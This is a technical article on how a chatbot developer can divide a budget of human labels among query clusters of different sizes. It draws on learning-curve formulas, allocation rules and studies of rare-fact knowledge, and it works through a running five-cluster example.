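Each additional training label in a cluster helps less than the one before. If the error that training can remove shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the ten-thousandth label in a cluster reduces error a thousandth as much as the hundredth. To get the lowest average error, a developer should then move some labels from the most common queries to rarer ones, with the number depending on how steeply the error falls. The few measurements on language models show error falling much less steeply than this, which makes the best division close to proportional allocation.

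### The shape of a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error in a cluster falls as a developer adds training labels there. The first few labels may do almost nothing, because the model can't yet tell a pattern from an accident. After that the error falls steadily, and each doubling of the labels removes about the same fraction of what is left to remove. In the end the curve flattens out at a floor that more labels can't lower, for example because annotators disagree about which answers are good. Apart from the early stretch, a short formula describes the curve:

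error = aₖ · nₖ^(−b) + floor

A larger aₖ means labels can remove more error, and a larger b means they remove it faster. If aₖ is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the removable error (the part above the floor) is 1/√nₖ.

| Labels in the cluster | Removable error | Bad answers that one more label prevents, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 158 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

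Halving the removable error always takes four times as many labels. A cluster with 100 labels needs 300 more, and a cluster with 10,000 needs 30,000 more.

Heavy traffic can make up for this. In the running example, users send a thousand times as many messages about writing as about suicide and self-harm. If both clusters have the same curve, the ten-thousandth label on writing prevents as many bad answers as the hundredth on self-harm. Labels on writing still help after that point, but the next label does more good on self-harm, even if the developer counts every bad answer as equally harmful.

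### The division that minimises average error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned this reasoning into a rule. They studied groups of people and images rather than clusters of queries, but the algebra is the same. The average error after training is the sum of the clusters' errors, each weighted by its traffic share wₖ. The floors don't depend on the labels, so the developer only needs to minimise

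Σ wₖaₖnₖ^(−b)

One more label in cluster k lowers this sum by about b · wₖaₖ / nₖ^(1+b). As with Neyman allocation, these gains must be equal at the best division, so nₖ^(1+b) must be proportional to wₖaₖ. Taking the root gives

nₖ = n · (wₖaₖ)^(1/(1+b)) / Σ (wⱼaⱼ)^(1/(1+b))

The power 1/(1+b) is less than 1, so it shrinks the differences between clusters. When b is 0.5, a cluster with a thousand times the traffic gets only a hundred times the labels. Small clusters get more than their traffic share because they are still on the steep part of their curves, not out of fairness to small groups.

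The table below applies the rule to the running example, with aₖ = 1 in every cluster and b = 0.5.

| Cluster | Labels: proportional | Labels: training rule | Labels: equal | Removable error: proportional | Removable error: training rule | Removable error: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 5,000 | 4,165 | 2,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Common facts | 3,000 | 2,963 | 2,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
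| C. Obscure facts | 1,200 | 1,608 | 2,000 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| D. Health and medication | 795 | 1,222 | 2,000 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 5 | 42 | 2,000 | 44.7% | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Average over all traffic | | | | 1.91% | 1.86% | 2.24% |

The training rule moves 835 labels from writing help and 37 from common facts to the three smallest clusters. This barely changes the average error, but it cuts the error in cluster E by two thirds. Proportional allocation would need only 5% more labels to match the rule, while equal allocation would need 44% more.

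The figures for cluster E are uncertain because the formula doesn't cover very small numbers of labels. Rolf and colleagues assume it holds only above some minimum number of examples per group, which they set between 50 and 2,500 in their own fits. Five and 42 labels both fall below that range. So few labels might teach the model almost nothing, in which case the developer should either give the cluster a few hundred labels or rely on labels from elsewhere.

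If all the curves are alike, a cluster with no more than an average share of traffic (a fifth, when there are five clusters) always gets at least its traffic share of the labels. A cluster with an above-average share can also gain labels, as Rolf and colleagues show with four groups that make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population. With b = 1, the second group's share of the labels rises from 30% to about 35%, although the average group share is only 25%. The largest group drops to 52%, and the two smallest get over 6% each. In the running example, the break-even point is a traffic share of about 29%, which is why common facts, at 30%, get almost exactly their traffic share of the labels.

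At b = 1, the rule allocates labels in proportion to the square root of traffic. As b increases, the rule approaches equal allocation, and as b approaches zero, it approaches proportional allocation, provided the aₖ are equal. If all clusters share one value of b, the best percentage split is the same for any budget. If they don't, clusters with smaller b, where the model learns more slowly, should get a growing share as the budget rises, because the value of each additional label falls more slowly there.

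The aₖ are also harder to measure than traffic shares or error rates. The current error rate can't substitute for aₖ because it includes the floor. If corrections can't teach the chatbot about the tax form it always gets wrong, that cluster has a 100% error rate but an aₖ of zero, so the rule gives it no labels.

### Tests on five small datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more or less education, and census records of men and women. Each dataset had two groups and one outcome to predict, such as whether a lesion was malignant. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the mix from all one group to all the other.

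In every dataset, the average loss (a measure of error) was nearly level over a wide middle range of group proportions, though the loss for each group could vary considerably. On the photographs, the average rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the examples. On the skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. So a developer who cares more about one group can often move labels towards it without raising the average loss much, as long as no group nearly disappears from the data. Giving a small group's examples more weight during training also helped, but less than collecting a better mix.

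The fitted curves support the general shape more than the convenient value of b = 0.5. Only the photograph dataset had exponents near 0.5, at 0.47 and 0.54 for its two groups. In the other four datasets, the exponents ranged from 0.018 to 0.21. The exponents also differed between groups in the same dataset (0.018 for women and 0.21 for men in the census records), whereas the simple rule assumes they are equal.

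A developer would have to estimate the curves from a pilot. Rolf and colleagues tried this on the book reviews, fitting the two curves to 2,500 reviews from each genre. They then used the curves to choose the mix for a new training set that would minimize error on the worse-predicted genre, rather than average error. Over ten trials, each with a new pilot, the share given to one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a training set of 5,000 reviews, and from less than one review to 82% for a set of 40,000.

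Despite these swings, the fitted mixes had a lower average loss in the worse genre over the ten trials than either proportional or equal allocation, and their loss over all reviews was no higher. But a company divides its budget only once, and its pilot could be one of the bad ones. The swings were larger when the new set's size was further from the pilot's, so it is safer to spend the budget in stages and refit the curves as labels arrive, as a system called Slice Tuner does.

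All five models were small classifiers that chose among a few categories. A language model's pretraining text covers most topics, so we have no reason to expect its curves to be equally steep.

### Flatter curves in language models

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fitted similar curves for a language model. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on a mixture of general instructions, mathematics and code, with 660,000 tokens of each. Then they retrained it with a third, half, twice or three times as much data from one domain, and measured how well it predicted the text of new examples. The exponents were between 0.043 and 0.051, about a tenth of the 0.5 in the example above.

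When the exponent b is 0.05, doubling the data removes only 3% of the removable loss, compared with 29% when b is 0.5. The value of each additional label also falls more slowly. The hundredth label is worth about 126 times as much as the ten-thousandth, compared with 1,000 times when b is 0.5. Putting b = 0.05 into the training rule gives the five clusters 4,886, 3,004, 1,255, 848 and 7 labels, which is close to proportional allocation. Cluster E drops to 7 labels from 42 under the steeper curve.

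Li and colleagues fitted five parameters per domain to five training runs, so their exponents could easily be wrong. They also measured how well the model predicted reference answers, not how often a person would reject the model's own answers. But four of the five datasets in *Representation Matters* also had small exponents, so b = 0.5 looks like the exception.

Reward models seem to improve slowly too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained them on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to real queries from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new queries. The quality of the picks rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, the first 4,200 comparisons added to the initial 600 bring 37% of the total improvement,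 while the last 260,000 or so bring 30%.

Aouad and colleagues explain this by comparing the task to choosing the best item from a pile. A developer with M comparisons learns about at most 2M answers and can do no better than pick the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. Having a hundred times as many answers therefore increases the improvement over the average by only a little more than half.

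Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, clearly did not fit the data. The exact formula is still uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model about as well and the researchers did not try a power law with a floor. The comparisons also came from a large reward model instead of people. The growth kept the same shape when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, which suggests that ordinary human disagreement would not change it much.

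Performance on some tasks levels off much earlier. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model that judges answers against written criteria improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. A second model, which writes the criteria, scored 85.6 after 1,000 examples and 86.0 after 12,000. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), by contrast, reward models kept improving with more data from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and the smaller models gradually caught up with the larger ones. Criteria that spell out what a good answer looks like leave the judge less to learn, which may explain its early plateau. None of these experiments produced separate curves for the topics in a chatbot's traffic, so they don't show which topics will level off first.

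The other finding from the small classifiers, that the average hides large changes within groups, does seem to carry over. Li and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four mixtures of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning collection. Across the mixtures, its average score on six tests stayed between 60.2 and 63.8, but its score on a coding test ranged from 44.5 to 71.3, and on following precise instructions from 45.8 to 65.3. The mixture chosen from fitted curves had the best average, but only by 0.2 points.

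That mixture also required more examples of precise instructions than the collection contained, so the researchers repeated the ones they had. The model did worse on the test of precise instructions than with the original mixture, perhaps because it had learned the repeated examples too closely. A formula for dividing labels can likewise assign a small cluster more labels than it has distinct queries.

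### When labels in one cluster help another

So far we have assumed that each label helps only its own cluster. In practice, correcting an overconfident answer about a medicine may also make the chatbot more careful about tax. Because of this spillover, a small cluster may improve even if the developer gives it few labels.

Rolf and colleagues allow for spillover by adding to the curve a second term that falls as the total number of labels from all groups grows. The budget fixes that total, so the term is the same for every division and doesn't change which one is best, though it does make the choice matter less. For the book reviews, students and census records, error fell faster with the total number of examples than with the group's own number. For the photographs of animals and vehicles, only the group's own examples seemed to reduce error.

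In the experiments with Llama 3.2, adding general instruction data also improved performance on mathematics and code, probably because users phrase those questions as instructions too. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues' formula converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of the domain's own data. With their fitted values, 1.32 million tokens of instructions and mathematics count as about 200 tokens of code, far too few to explain the improvement they saw. Because they held the other domains constant while fitting each curve, their data provided little information about how one domain affects another.

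Their test of a medical chatbot is more useful. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions scored 76.8% on biomedical research questions, and purely medical data scored 76.4%. The gap is too small to show that the mixture was better, but evidently two thirds of the medical data could be replaced with general instructions without lowering the score. Spillover may explain part of this, and a flat curve would explain much of the rest. With b = 0.05, cutting the medical data by two thirds raises the removable loss by only about 6%.

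*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that training on one domain can help another because domains share some basic skills. It can also hurt, because domains need specialised skills too, and these compete for the model's limited capacity. In this account, the best mixture gives more weight to the domains that are harder to learn.

Training on skin-lesion images from the largest of several medical studies made a model perform worse on images from the others. That study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every lesion in it was benign. Rolf and colleagues trained one model with SONIC and one without, then tested both on images from the other studies. The model trained without SONIC gave a malignant lesion a higher risk score than a benign one 90.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the model trained with it. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a large cluster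 made up almost entirely of requests it should refuse could plausibly learn to refuse too often in other clusters.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether a developer can predict where spillover will be strong before buying labels. They studied classifiers of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and toxic comments. For each way of splitting a dataset into two groups, they fine-tuned a model on each of 11 mixtures of the same total size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Some groups didn't need any examples of their own. The X-ray model, for instance, was as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data included none of them as when it included only them. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any from that source.

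How differently the model represented two groups internally was a better guide to which groups needed more data than rarity or poor performance. Groups that were rare in the model's earlier training didn't consistently gain more from extra examples, and neither did groups on which the model performed badly. A classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, much like the embeddings that Clio uses. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists for inputs with the same correct answer, on a scale from 0 (the groups are identical) to 1 (they don't overlap at all). When the model represents two groups similarly, an example from one is nearly as useful for training as an example from the other.

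In the digit example, the model had to say whether a red or green digit was odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, and the model represented red and green digits almost identically. Training only on red digits did not reduce its accuracy on green ones. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as red and green ones (0.17 on the scale), and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when the training data left it out.

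Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit for models whose internal representations stay fixed while the last layer learns. If the groups differ by at most ε, changing the mix can't change a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This guarantee is loose, because an ε of only 0.05 still allows a change of ten percentage points beyond the overall change. In tests with two large models for reading X-rays, the link was stronger than the theorem requires, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.95 between separation and sensitivity to the mix. As the method predicted, balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity did almost nothing.

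A chatbot developer could use the same idea to decide which clusters may share labels, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The tests all involved yes-or-no answers, and Alloula and colleagues leave mixing data for language models to future work. A map of topics can't replace the measurement, because two subjects can be far apart on Clio's map even when the chatbot makes the same kind of mistake in both.

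### More queries or more labels per query?

The developer also has to decide how to divide the labels among the queries in a cluster. A thousand comparisons could cover a thousand queries, or a hundred queries with ten pairs of answers each.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a reward model on solutions to mathematics problems, using up to 11,000 problems with up to 40 solutions each. For the same amount of data, they consistently got better results from more problems with fewer solutions each than from fewer problems with more solutions. With 40 solutions per problem, the reward model improved almost linearly as they added problems, up to the full 11,000. This is consistent with the flat curves above, because a model can learn something from a new kind of problem that it can't learn from another solution to an old one.

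Adding queries helped less in the later stage of training, when Hou and colleagues used reward models to train a chatbot on more than 200,000 of them. The chatbot's scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. Those queries needed no new human labels. The researchers suspect that errors in the reward model set the limit. If so, better preference data would be more valuable than more queries at that stage.

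Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared two, three and four ranked answers per query, reducing the number of queries to keep the total number of ranked answers the same. An early 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.16 when fine-tuned on 24,000 queries with two answers each, and 57.50 on 12,000 queries with four answers each.

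The comparison favours longer rankings, though. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of two contains one, so the half-sized set held three times as many pairs. The extra answers came from other language models, and a reward model did the ranking. Song and colleagues show that longer rankings are good value if an annotator can rank four answers for about the price of judging two pairs. That price may be realistic for short replies but is unlikely for answers that take several minutes to read.

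*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated annotators labeling data on a fixed budget to test reward models, rather than train them. Collecting more answers per query made the test better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but the benefit shrank quickly. The extra answers made little difference in predicting how well a chatbot trained on the reward model would perform.

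Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, explain in theory why variety usually wins. If a developer estimates a chatbot's quality from a sample of queries, part of the error comes from the choice of queries, and no number of extra answers to the same queries can reduce it. When every answer costs the same, one answer per query is therefore best. When a new query costs more than another answer to an old one, the best number of answers per query is about

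√( (cost of a new query / cost of an extra answer) × (variance within queries / variance between queries) )

but never less than one. Tang and colleagues had computing costs in mind, and they give no formula for the number of human labels. But survey statisticians use the same calculation to decide how many people to interview in each village, so it should give a rough guide for annotators as well. Suppose that understanding a query takes an annotator four times as long as judging one answer, and that answers to the same query vary in quality as much as the queries' averages do. Two answers per query is then best. If checking each answer takes longer than understanding the query, as it often will with medical advice, the annotator should move on to a new query after one.

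## How much extra weight should rare queries get?

Proportional allocation gives rare clusters so few labels that a developer learns almost nothing about them. The cheapest remedy is to give every cluster a few hundred labels first and divide the rest in proportion to traffic, which works as long as there are only a few dozen clusters. Rules that shift more labels to rare clusters, such as equal numbers for every cluster, depend heavily on how finely the developer has divided the traffic. Chatbots make more mistakes on obscure facts, but none of these rules is a good way to reach questions about them, because most of those questions are in large clusters.

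### Rare requests and rare facts

The long tail of chatbot traffic consists of many query types that are each rare but together make up a noticeable part of the total. People use "long tail" both for rare kinds of request, such as how to tune a harpsichord, and for common kinds of request about rare facts, such as who wrote a little-known novel. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, a 1996 novel by Stuart Woods. GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

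A system like Clio would probably group this question with thousands of others about books. Because its summaries leave out private details, a question about an obscure person can look just like one about a film star. Giving small clusters more labels doesn't help with such questions. The running example has separate clusters for common and obscure facts, but a developer would have to deliberately create that split, for instance by checking how many people view the Wikipedia page on the question's subject.

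Once the developer has made the split, rare facts may not need extra weight, because there are so many of them. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) ranks rivers by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024. The top 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with a page, received a third of the views, and the long list of least-viewed rivers received another third. If chatbot users' questions follow the same pattern, a third of the labels in a random sample of river questions would already go to obscure rivers. But a cluster on a rarely raised topic, such as harpsichords, might get no labels.

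### Do chatbots still know less about rare things?

Sun and colleagues generated 18,171 questions from templates, with equal numbers about popular, middling and rare subjects. GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of the questions about popular subjects, 33% about middling ones and 19% about rare ones. It could also reply "unsure", and it did so more often for rare subjects, so the share of wrong answers also fell, from 23% for popular subjects to 16% for rare ones. Among the questions it tried to answer, it got 63% right for popular subjects and 54% for rare ones. Rare subjects therefore had a higher error rate than popular ones if annotators count "unsure" as an error, but a lower rate if they accept it as an answer.

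*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys later work and describes similar weaknesses in minority languages, less-documented cultures, specialist subjects and neglected periods of history. In one study it cites, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs.

Newer models still have the gap, though its size is harder to measure. Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A program split each description into about 27 claims and looked for support on the subject's Wikipedia page. It found support for 74% to 88% of the claims about popular subjects and 50% to 63% of those about rare ones. Some of this difference comes from the checking, because a little-known river has a short page that may not mention a true claim. When the program could also use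 other Wikipedia pages, the gap roughly halved for all three kinds of subject.

In *CommonWhy* (2026), every model did worse on questions about rare subjects than on questions about popular ones. The paper built both kinds of question from the same set of common-sense rules, so the gap can't be due to people asking harder questions about rare subjects.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models never learned the rare facts or can't retrieve them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, showed each model the passage leading up to each fact and had it supply the missing name or date. A model that could do this had stored the fact. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in four different wordings, and counted it as recalled only if the model answered all four.

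Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. When it could reason before answering, these figures rose to 96% and 83%. If a model has already stored most rare facts, annotators may not need to teach them one by one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that later training could improve recall in general, but they didn't test this.

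However, Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and models don't know everything. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, down to the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got nearly everything right at the easiest levels, but the best scored only about 22% to 28% at the hardest. Li assigned each question's level based on which of six models could answer it, so some of the decline is built in. But among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones knew hardly more than older ones of the same size, so better training methods alone don't seem to be closing the gap.

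Not every test finds that models' statements about rare subjects are less reliable. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) had models list whatever facts they could about 600 subjects. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but 69% of what it wrote about the least popular group was supported, compared with 62% for the most popular. It may have left out facts it was likely to get wrong. With DeepSeek V3.2, support fell from 48% for popular subjects to 37% for rare ones. A model has less choice about what to mention when a user asks for one particular fact, so the *Head-to-Tail* questions are probably a better guide to such requests.

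These tests mostly measure what models can answer from memory. A chatbot that searches the web can look up a rare fact, although Badhe and colleagues note that search systems may also favour popular documents. A developer should measure the gap between common and rare queries with the chatbot's search tools on before giving rare queries extra labels.

### From proportional to equal

For clusters that are rare in themselves, a simple family of rules sets how much extra weight they get:

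nₖ = n · wₖ^α / Σ wⱼ^α

Setting α to 1 gives proportional allocation, and setting it to 0 gives every cluster the same number of labels. An α of 0.5 makes the labels proportional to the square root of traffic, so a cluster with a hundred times the traffic gets ten times the labels. The training rule derived from learning curves also belongs to this family if every cluster's curve has the same shape. Its α is about 0.67 for the steep curve in the earlier example and about 0.95 for the flatter curves in language models.

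A developer can instead set a minimum for every cluster and divide the remaining labels in proportion to traffic. The last column of the table shows the result with a minimum of 300, which directly changes only cluster E.

| Cluster | Proportional (α = 1) | Square-root (α = 0.5) | Equal (α = 0) | Minimum of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 5,000 | 3,711 | 2,000 | 4,852 |
| B. Common facts | 3,000 | 2,874 | 2,000 | 2,911 |
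| C. Obscure facts | 1,200 | 1,818 | 2,000 | 1,165 |
| D. Health and medication | 795 | 1,480 | 2,000 | 772 |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 5 | 117 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Variance × n of the overall error rate | 0.0537 | 0.0457 | 0.0597 | 0.0553 |
| Margin of error in E (percentage points) | 26 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Square-root allocation gives a more precise overall error rate than proportional allocation here, but only because the model's answers happen to be least predictable in the smaller clusters. If the model were nearly always right on rare queries, the extra labels there would make the overall estimate less precise. The minimum of 300 is safer because it moves only 295 labels. It raises the variance by 3% but shrinks the margin of error in cluster E from 26 points to 3.4.

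A minimum also protects clusters much smaller than E. If one message in a million were about harpsichords, square-root allocation would give that cluster only about five labels.

### What do the extra labels buy?

Some developers may want to favour rare clusters because they expect more errors there. The tests above support that expectation for rare facts, but they don't compare rare and common kinds of request. A cover letter for a harpsichord maker is an unusual request but probably no harder to write than other cover letters, so rarity is a poor substitute for a measured error rate.

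A better reason to give rare clusters extra weight is that they may contain kinds of failure nobody has seen. Suppose a chatbot makes a particular mistake in 1% of its answers on some subject. Five labels have a 5% chance of including at least one example, 117 labels have a 69% chance, and 300 have a 95% chance. In a large cluster, proportional allocation already supplies enough labels to find the mistake. In a small cluster it doesn't, and the overall error rate can't reveal the mistake either, since even a cluster that always fails adds only its share of traffic to that rate. Badhe and colleagues give an example from medical imaging, where a model with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

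But some of the extra labels may go to messages about other topics. In the earlier example of a topic that makes up one message in 2,000, a small sorting error filled two thirds of the cluster with unrelated messages. Of 300 labels, only about 100 would be about the topic, and the chance of finding the mistake that occurs in 1% of answers would drop from 95% to 63%. Having an LLM check that each message is about the topic before paying a person to read the answer would avoid much of this waste.

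Extra weight can also help people whose language or dialect is rare in the traffic. Badhe and colleagues report that models trained mostly on English make more errors in Swahili and Burmese, and that models are much less accurate when asked in Amharic about everyday life in Ethiopia than when asked about life in the United States. They also cite tests in which models failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they could solve in standard English. There is a strong case for using human labels in rare languages because automatic checks may also work less well there. When Braslavski and colleagues translated a collection of human-checked facts into Chinese, their program found support for 54% of them, while people had found support for 62%. The checks could be even less reliable in Amharic, which is less widely used than Chinese.

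Clustering by topic may not separate these users from everyone else, because a homework question in Amharic can fall in the same cluster as one in English. Clio records each conversation's language as a separate attribute, so a developer could set a minimum for each language as well as each topic. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. A subject that is rare overall can therefore be important to one group of users.

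For training, the case for extra weight is weaker. Rare clusters may improve through spillover from training on other clusters, and in tests by Alloula and colleagues, rare groups didn't consistently gain more from extra examples. But the gaps between languages suggest that improvements in English don't fully carry over to other languages, so a developer shouldn't assume that spillover without testing it.

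With the flat learning curves of language models (b = 0.05), the choice of rule hardly affects the average removable error. In the running example, this average is 0.3% higher in relative terms under square-root allocation than under proportional allocation, and 2% higher under equal allocation. A developer can therefore give rare clusters more training labels without much harm to the other clusters, but the extra labels are unlikely to improve the rare clusters much either.

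Badhe and colleagues describe other drawbacks. Weighting errors on rare material more heavily during training can cause a model to forget common material. Models are also more likely to repeat rare training examples word for word, so training on them repeatedly raises the risk of exposing someone's personal details. And few people may know enough about a rare subject to label answers on it.

### Splitting a cluster gives it more labels

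Under equal allocation, merging the two clusters of facts earlier cut their share of the labels, and splitting a cluster raises its share. Suppose a developer divides writing help into ten clusters of the same size, such as emails, cover letters and poems, and leaves the other four clusters whole. Writing then gets ten times as many labels as health, although users' queries haven't changed. Because the budget is fixed, the extra labels come from the other clusters.

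| Rule | Writing: one cluster | Writing: ten clusters | Self-harm: before the split | Self-harm: after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,000 | 7,143 | 2,000 | 714 |
| Square-root | 3,711 | 6,511 | 117 | 65 |
| Proportional | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |

Splitting a cluster into m equal parts multiplies its total number of labels by m^(1−α), relative to the clusters that stay whole. For m = 10, the factor is 10 under equal allocation, about 3.2 under square-root allocation and 1 under proportional allocation.

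Giving every cluster the same number of labels may still favour common topics if the clusters are created automatically. The k-means algorithm tends to place more centres where there are more messages, so a popular subject may be split into 50 clusters while a rare one gets a single cluster or is merged into a neighbouring one. Equal allocation could then come close to dividing the labels by traffic.

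Fine clustering also leaves too few labels to give every cluster a useful minimum. A budget of 10,000 labels covers at most 33 clusters at 300 labels each. Clio's hierarchy runs from a few dozen broad groups to thousands of narrow ones, and with 5,000 clusters, equal allocation would provide two labels each. A developer could apply the minimum to the broad groups and divide labels by traffic within each one. A group's total then wouldn't depend on how finely it is split, but a rare subject in a large group can end up with almost no labels. Any narrow cluster of particular interest to the developer needs its own minimum.

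### Clusters too small to see

None of these rules can assign labels to a cluster that isn't on the list, and Clio leaves out clusters that fall below its minimum number of users or conversations. This excludes a topic that one person raises a thousand times. It also excludes a topic that a thousand people each raise once, if the full set of conversations is so large that the sample includes only a few of theirs.

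*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size for Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. With that threshold, a run on 100,000 conversations can only show topics that make up at least 0.05% of the sample. At the traffic shares in the running example, such a run would contain about 50 conversations on suicide and self-harm. Even with perfect clustering, chance alone would leave the topic below the threshold nearly half the time.

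A larger sample helps, because a million conversations would contain about 500 on the topic. At the earlier price, the run would cost around $490. But if the developer increases the number of clusters along with the sample, the algorithm may divide the 500 into several clusters, some of which could be too small to keep. The run would still miss a topic that comes up once in a million conversations.

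The developer can keep the discarded conversations as one "other" cluster and draw random messages from it. Because this cluster's share of traffic is known, the estimate of the overall error rate stays unbiased, and setting a minimum number of labels for the cluster gives some chance of finding unexpected failures. Sampling this way doesn't solve the privacy problem, because an annotator who reads a message learns much more than an analyst who sees a cluster's title. Labelling these messages would require at least as much privacy protection as the threshold provides, such as using only conversations that people have agreed to share.

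### Balanced clusters in fine-tuning

*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training evenly on all clusters makes a better model. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, CodeLlama on 75,000 programming examples and Llama 2 on 52,000 medical ones. They sorted each collection into four clusters by an estimate of how each example would change the model, so that examples in the same cluster would teach it similar things.

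Under equal sampling from every cluster, the programming model averaged 55.8% on four tests, versus 57.6% under random sampling. The medical model averaged 48.3% under equal sampling and 48.5% under random sampling. Equal sampling therefore did not help with the full collections, and may have done some harm.

Their own method, CluSTER, cuts every cluster to the size of the smallest, favouring varied examples over typical ones. It then weights the examples so that each cluster affects the model in proportion to its original size. With 79% of the programming examples, CluSTER scored 56.8% with the weights and 55.5% without them, while a random selection of the same size scored 56.2%. The balanced selection seems to have helped only when the weights restored the original mix. But these differences are small, and scores on individual tests often varied by one to three points between repeated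 runs.

The weights may also explain why changing the number of clusters made little difference. If a cluster's weight is proportional to its size, splitting it into ten smaller clusters doesn't increase its total influence.

The experiment provides little evidence about very rare queries, because Kim and colleagues prevented any cluster from growing to more than 1.5 times the average size. They kept most of the programming data even after cutting every cluster to match the smallest. In the running example, the smallest cluster has 0.05% of the traffic, so cutting all five to its size would discard 99.75% of the data. After weighting, each example about self-harm would count a thousandth as much as an example about writing.

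## Should labels go to the clusters where the model errs?

Error-proportional allocation gives each cluster a share of the labels equal to its share of the model's mistakes. In the running example, more than half of the labels go to obscure facts. The rule suits a developer who wants to collect examples of mistakes, but it measures the overall error rate no more precisely than random sampling does. For training, it works well only if labels can remove about the same fraction of the mistakes in every cluster. This is often not true of factual questions, because corrections are better at teaching a model to stop guessing than at teaching it missing facts. The developer also has to find the mistakes first, and users point out only a minority of them.

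### Labels in proportion to mistakes

A cluster's share of the mistakes depends on both its traffic and its error rate, so the rule is

nₖ = n · wₖeₖ / Σ wⱼeⱼ

| Cluster | Share of all mistakes | Proportional | Neyman | Error-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 15.2% | 5,000 | 3,369 | 1,515 |
| B. Common facts | 18.2% | 3,000 | 2,829 | 1,818 |
| C. Obscure facts | 54.5% | 1,200 | 2,647 | 5,455 |
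| D. Health and medication | 12.0% | 795 | 1,148 | 1,205 |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 0.1% | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistakes annotators would find | | 660 | 1,090 | 1,860 |
| Variance × n of the overall error rate | | 0.0537 | 0.0432 | 0.0616 |

Annotators would find nearly three times as many mistakes as under proportional allocation, which is useful if they write a correction for each one. But the rule is a poor way to measure the model's error rate, because the estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. With the rule's nₖ, each cluster's term in the variance formula becomes wₖ(1 − eₖ) · e / n, where e is the overall error rate. For any set of clusters, these terms add up to e(1 − e) / n, which is the variance under simple random sampling.

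Error-proportional allocation is also more sensitive to bad estimates than Neyman allocation. When error rates are low, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the error rate. If a pilot estimate of a cluster's error rate is four times the true rate, Neyman allocation roughly doubles that cluster's weight, while error-proportional allocation quadruples it.

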